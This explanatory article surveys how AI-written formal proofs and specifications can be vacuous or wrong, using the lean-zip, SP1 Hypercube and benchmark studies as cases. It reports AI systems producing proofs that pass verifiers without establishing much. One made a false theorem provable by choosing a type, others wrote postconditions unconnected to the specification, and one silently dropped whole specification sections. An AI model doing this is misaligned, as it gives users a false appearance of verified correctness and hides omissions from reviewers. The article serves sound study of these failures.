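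A theorem can also be useless because its assumptions can never hold. "If P, then Q" is true for any Q when P never holds, and a proof that relies on this is called vacuous. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case in which researchers gave an AI system the deliberately false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45. The system translated the statement into Lean but made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the translated statement can be proved even though its conclusion is false.

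Tools can detect many vacuous proofs. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check that replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary unknown statement. If the proof still compiles, it didn't depend on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other. The researchers added the check after finding contradictory assumptions in a theorem that had passed an earlier review for faithfulness to the original.

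The check wouldn't catch the sorting method, because that method's proof does depend on its conclusion. Most existing techniques have the same limit, according to the Amazon paper *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*. The paper instead measures how much of a Dafny program its proof covers.

### What a proof takes on trust

The trusted base is everything that has to be right for a proof to be meaningful but has no proof of its own. It usually includes the proof assistant's kernel, the specification, the model of the programming language or processor, and any axioms. It also includes any tool that translates the program into the proof assistant's language, and the compiler and runtime that turn verified source code into a running program.

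Engineers can shrink the trusted base by proving some of their assumptions. Category first proved its theorem about blockchain fees for a model of the balance checks. It later proved that the real C++ function was equivalent to the model, so nobody has to trust that the two match.

If engineers don't prove that code matches its specification, a mistake can last for years. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) examines a verified library for ML-KEM, an encryption standard meant to withstand quantum computers. It reports that the library's formal specification had computed a different function from the standard since its first version in August 2024. The developers had marked the proof that the code matched the specification as "admitted", so the proof tool accepted it without checking. Symbolic Software is in a dispute with the library's developer, Cryspen, so this is one side's account.

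### A buffer overflow beneath a verified program

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression format in Lean, and proved it correct. According to one main theorem, compressing and then decompressing any input smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. This theorem would also hold for two functions that returned their input unchanged, but lean-zip has further proofs about the compression method and checksums.

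kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts an attempt to break it. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that the attacker, a Claude agent, wouldn't know the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, or 105.8 million runs in total. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two faults elsewhere.

One bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which had no theorems proved about it. It used the file size stated in an archive's header without checking it against the real file. A 156-byte archive with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

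The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, and on a 64-bit machine that sum can wrap around:

```
n           = 2^64 - 1
n + 24      = 2^64 + 23
after wrap  = 23
```

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and allows a read of up to 2^64 − 1. Java's binary search had the same kind of mistake. When the post appeared, the bug affected every released version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending.

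Neither fault contradicted the theorems. The result is good evidence for the verified code, since more than a hundred million runs found no faults in it. The blogger compares the result with a 2011 study of CompCert, in which random testing found bugs in the compiler's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisations.

### The SP1 Hypercube bug

SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct Labs, runs RISC-V programs and produces cryptographic evidence that each run was correct, so others can trust the result without rerunning the program. It represents each instruction as a set of equations. In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and the company Nethermind had verified the "correctness of the entire core" in Lean, covering 62 instructions.

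According to Gunton (2026) in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, an analysis published by the Ethereum Foundation, the theorem for a given instruction states that if the recorded values satisfy the equations, the step has the effect that the official RISC-V description requires. This helps stop an incorrect run from passing as correct. The companies had not proved the converse, that every correct run satisfies the equations, and the bug was in that direction.

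The instruction JALR jumps to an address that it calculates by adding a constant to a register and setting the lowest bit of the sum to zero. SP1 Hypercube left out the last step and then required the result to be a multiple of four:

```
register + constant   = 4097
RISC-V jumps to       4096
SP1 Hypercube tries   4097, which is not a multiple of 4
```

The part of the system that produces the evidence crashes on such a program. An attacker might use this crash to stop the service, but not to get a false result accepted. The theorem about JALR assumed that the sum was already a multiple of four, which excluded these cases. The official RISC-V test suite exposed the bug, and Succinct fixed it in the next release.

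Gunton's colleague Alex Hicks then had a language model list every theorem's assumptions and conclusion and compare them with the RISC-V specification. One theorem, for an instruction that compares two numbers, was vacuous because a copying mistake made it assume that the same value was both 0 and 1. The theorems about loading two or four bytes from memory used the specification for loading one. Several other proofs were unfinished or missing. Of the 62 instructions, 51 had complete, correct proofs.

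The comparison instruction turned out to be implemented correctly, so the faulty theorem had not hidden a bug, but it would have hidden any bug that a later change introduced.

### "Verified but Vacuous"

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI-written "verified" programs have such gaps. The researchers work for Emergence AI, which develops a verified coding agent. They distinguish three kinds of failure: the verifier rejects the proof, the proof has no connection to the separate specification, or the specification doesn't capture what the user wanted.

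To detect the second kind, they check whether any postcondition mentions a definition from the specification file. Suppose that file defines `MaxCorrect`, which describes the largest number in a list, but the method's only postcondition is `result >= 0`. A method that always returns 0 would pass the verifier but fail this check.

The researchers rebuilt an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python, using Claude Opus 4.7 as the model. They ran it ten times on each problem in three collections of short programming tasks:

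| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Dafny still proved that the earlier system's programs would terminate and contained no undefined operations, and 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed that collection's original tests, so the result does not mean that 98% of AI-written proofs are worthless. The system's prompt contained an example with no postcondition, and the model copied its form. The check can also reject a good specification, such as the postcondition `r == 2 * x`, which is meaningful even though it mentions no separate definition. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge both points. The table shows that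 Dafny's acceptance rate is almost useless as a measure of how much the proofs establish.

The researchers tested Emergence AI's own system, VCG, for the third kind of failure. VCG rejects any program that fails their check. On one set of Rust problems, it fully verified 1,080 programs, but 124 of them (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On another set, 229 of 1,545 verified programs (14.8%) failed. Some of these failures may have come from translating Dafny into Rust, or from the tests themselves.

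The researchers then checked the specifications of the 1,316 programs in the second set that had passed. They compared each precondition with a reference and ran each postcondition on right and wrong outputs. Only 535 specifications passed, so about 35% of the 1,545 verified programs had both working code and a specification that passed these checks.

Wrong specifications can also make the code worse. Emergence AI's *VCG* reports that an earlier Python version passed tests 14 to 16 percentage points less often than the same model writing code directly. The company attributes the gap to specifications that misread the requirements, but adds that the model may have seen some of the coding problems during training.

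### Whether specification is the new bottleneck

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, argue that because proofs are now easy to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. If the specification or model is wrong, the result is wrong even when the proof is valid. For example, before anyone can verify a queue that several threads share, someone has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, which operations other threads can interrupt, and whether the program can run out of memory.

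A model of the code can be wrong too. When researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a distributed database, keeps its copies consistent, it returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm. The description passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's implementation. Descriptions from leading AI models scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real code. Tolmach and Klaus recommend generating the model of the code mechanically, or running it and the program on the same random inputs and comparing the results.

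In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) agrees that proofs need no outside review, but says that definitions and models do. In the past, readers could assume that a verified compiler or kernel had a serious specification, because experts had staked their reputations on it and others had reviewed and built on the work. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, far more than such reviewers can cover. He wants developers to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they proved.

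Keles also doubts that all software has a precise notion of correctness. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define what an engine must do, but a good seat depends on guidelines, taste and what customers want. Fedorin (2026) argues in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that a better programming language can't settle whether a specification suits its purpose, because that usually depends on the world outside the program.

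These arguments are stronger against verifying a whole product than against verifying particular properties. Nobody can prove that a shopping page is pleasant to use, but a developer can prove that the total equals the sum of the prices plus tax. *Intent Formalization* (2026) treats specifications as a range, from tests that cover a few cases to descriptions complete enough to generate the program.

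### Requirements that many programs share

Specification is hardly a bottleneck when one requirement covers many programs, as in Anthropic's library proofs and Amazon's policy checks, or when a reference already exists, such as a published instruction set. Such a requirement takes careful work once, and each additional program adds little more. The SP1 Hypercube proofs used an existing RISC-V specification, but the mistakes were in the theorems that connected it to the product, so people have to review those theorems too.

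A requirement can also stay the same as a product changes. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study of AI-written banking software, people reviewed the specification but never read the code line by line. The central requirement was that transfers neither create nor destroy money. When the bank added scheduled payments, the code grew substantially, but the requirement and its proof did not change.

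A program could meet the same requirement, conserving money, while sending every payment to the wrong account or making no payments. The study relied on simulations and other specifications to cover what shared specifications leave out. It also found that the AI sometimes silently dropped whole sections when specifications grew beyond a few pages.

### Testing specifications

Engineers can't prove that a specification matches an intention that exists only in someone's head, but they can test it much as they test code. They give it valid and invalid inputs, and correct and incorrect outputs, and check which ones it accepts.

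*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a benchmark of 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site where contestants try to break each other's solutions with difficult inputs. In one example, the task is to find the first position of a value in a sorted array. For the value 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], counting from zero, the answer is 1. A specification that requires only that the position contain 20 would also accept 3, and a test with that wrong output exposes the mistake.

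The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The difficulty was often in writing the specification rather than solving the problem. When asked for ordinary Python code, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification. When it judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

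Language models' scores for writing specifications depend heavily on how hard the tests are. In *VeriScale*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models write wrong programs designed to satisfy weak specifications, including an insertion sort that returns an empty list. They used the outputs as new tests for an existing benchmark. GPT-5.5's score for writing specifications fell from 68.8% to 44.4%, while its score for writing code fell only from 96.8% to 86.2%. Building the larger test collection cost only $58.89 in model fees.

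Tests can also miss errors in a specification. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a specification that passes all its positive and negative tests but accepts none of the inputs the program is supposed to handle. Tests therefore have to check preconditions as well as results.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied several methods to the same AI-written specifications. Verus had accepted 7,081 programs along with their specifications. Of these, 23.6% failed at least one test on concrete inputs and outputs, and only 104 specifications were provably trivial. In one typical mistake, the specification for a function that returns the shortest list in a collection required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection. Given [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9].

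Overall, 42.3% of the specifications passed every check. Another 2,083 failed only because Verus could not prove them equivalent to a reference. Verus sometimes fails to prove true statements, so the true share of good specifications may be higher. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, which were far behind the leading models by late 2026. The models in the other studies also have successors, so all these rates probably understate what AI can now do.

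Some of the benchmark's reference specifications were wrong too. Automatic screening flagged 61 of the 762, and reviewers found a probable defect in 36 of those. One reference for finding the smallest element of an array didn't require the result to be in the array, while all 11 accepted AI-written versions did. Comparing a trusted specification with versions written by several models can therefore expose its mistakes.

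Having AI draft specifications and checking them with tests can work very well for small programs. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) compared AI-written Dafny specifications for 110 programs with manual ones. When the programs' existing tests were used to catch mistakes, only four specifications still had problems. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four after the researchers added examples that the specifications should reject.

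### What people still have to read

Automated drafting and testing remove much of the work of writing a specification, but someone who knows what the program is for still has to approve it. The studies measured how often specifications are wrong but not how long people take to review them, so the review time per program can only be estimated.

Reviewing the specification may take a person almost no time per program when many programs share a requirement and a tool applies it automatically. For a small program with its own purpose, *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) suggests limiting the specification to 1,500 words, or 15 minutes of reading. Its example, for a coding agent, had 926 words. At 15 minutes each, one person could review 160 programs in a 40-hour week. However, the suggested limit is for specifications in ordinary English, and formal ones probably take longer to read.

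Large systems require far more reading. The Signal proofs include 26,000 lines that people have to trust, and reading them carefully once would take 130 hours at an assumed 200 lines an hour. That is more than three weeks of full-time work, nearly as long as the whole project took. Later projects could reduce the reading by reusing the part that describes the processor.

Automatic screening can direct people to the most suspicious specifications. In the VerusEval study, reviewers read only 8% of the references, but nobody knows how many defects remained in the rest. *AuXSpec* (2026) compares a human review of all 300 reference problems in a benchmark with the errors that came up during proof work. Fourteen problems had a wrong specification. Proof attempts exposed five of them, three of which the reviewers also found. The reviewers alone found the other nine, each of which already had a completed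 proof based on the wrong statement.
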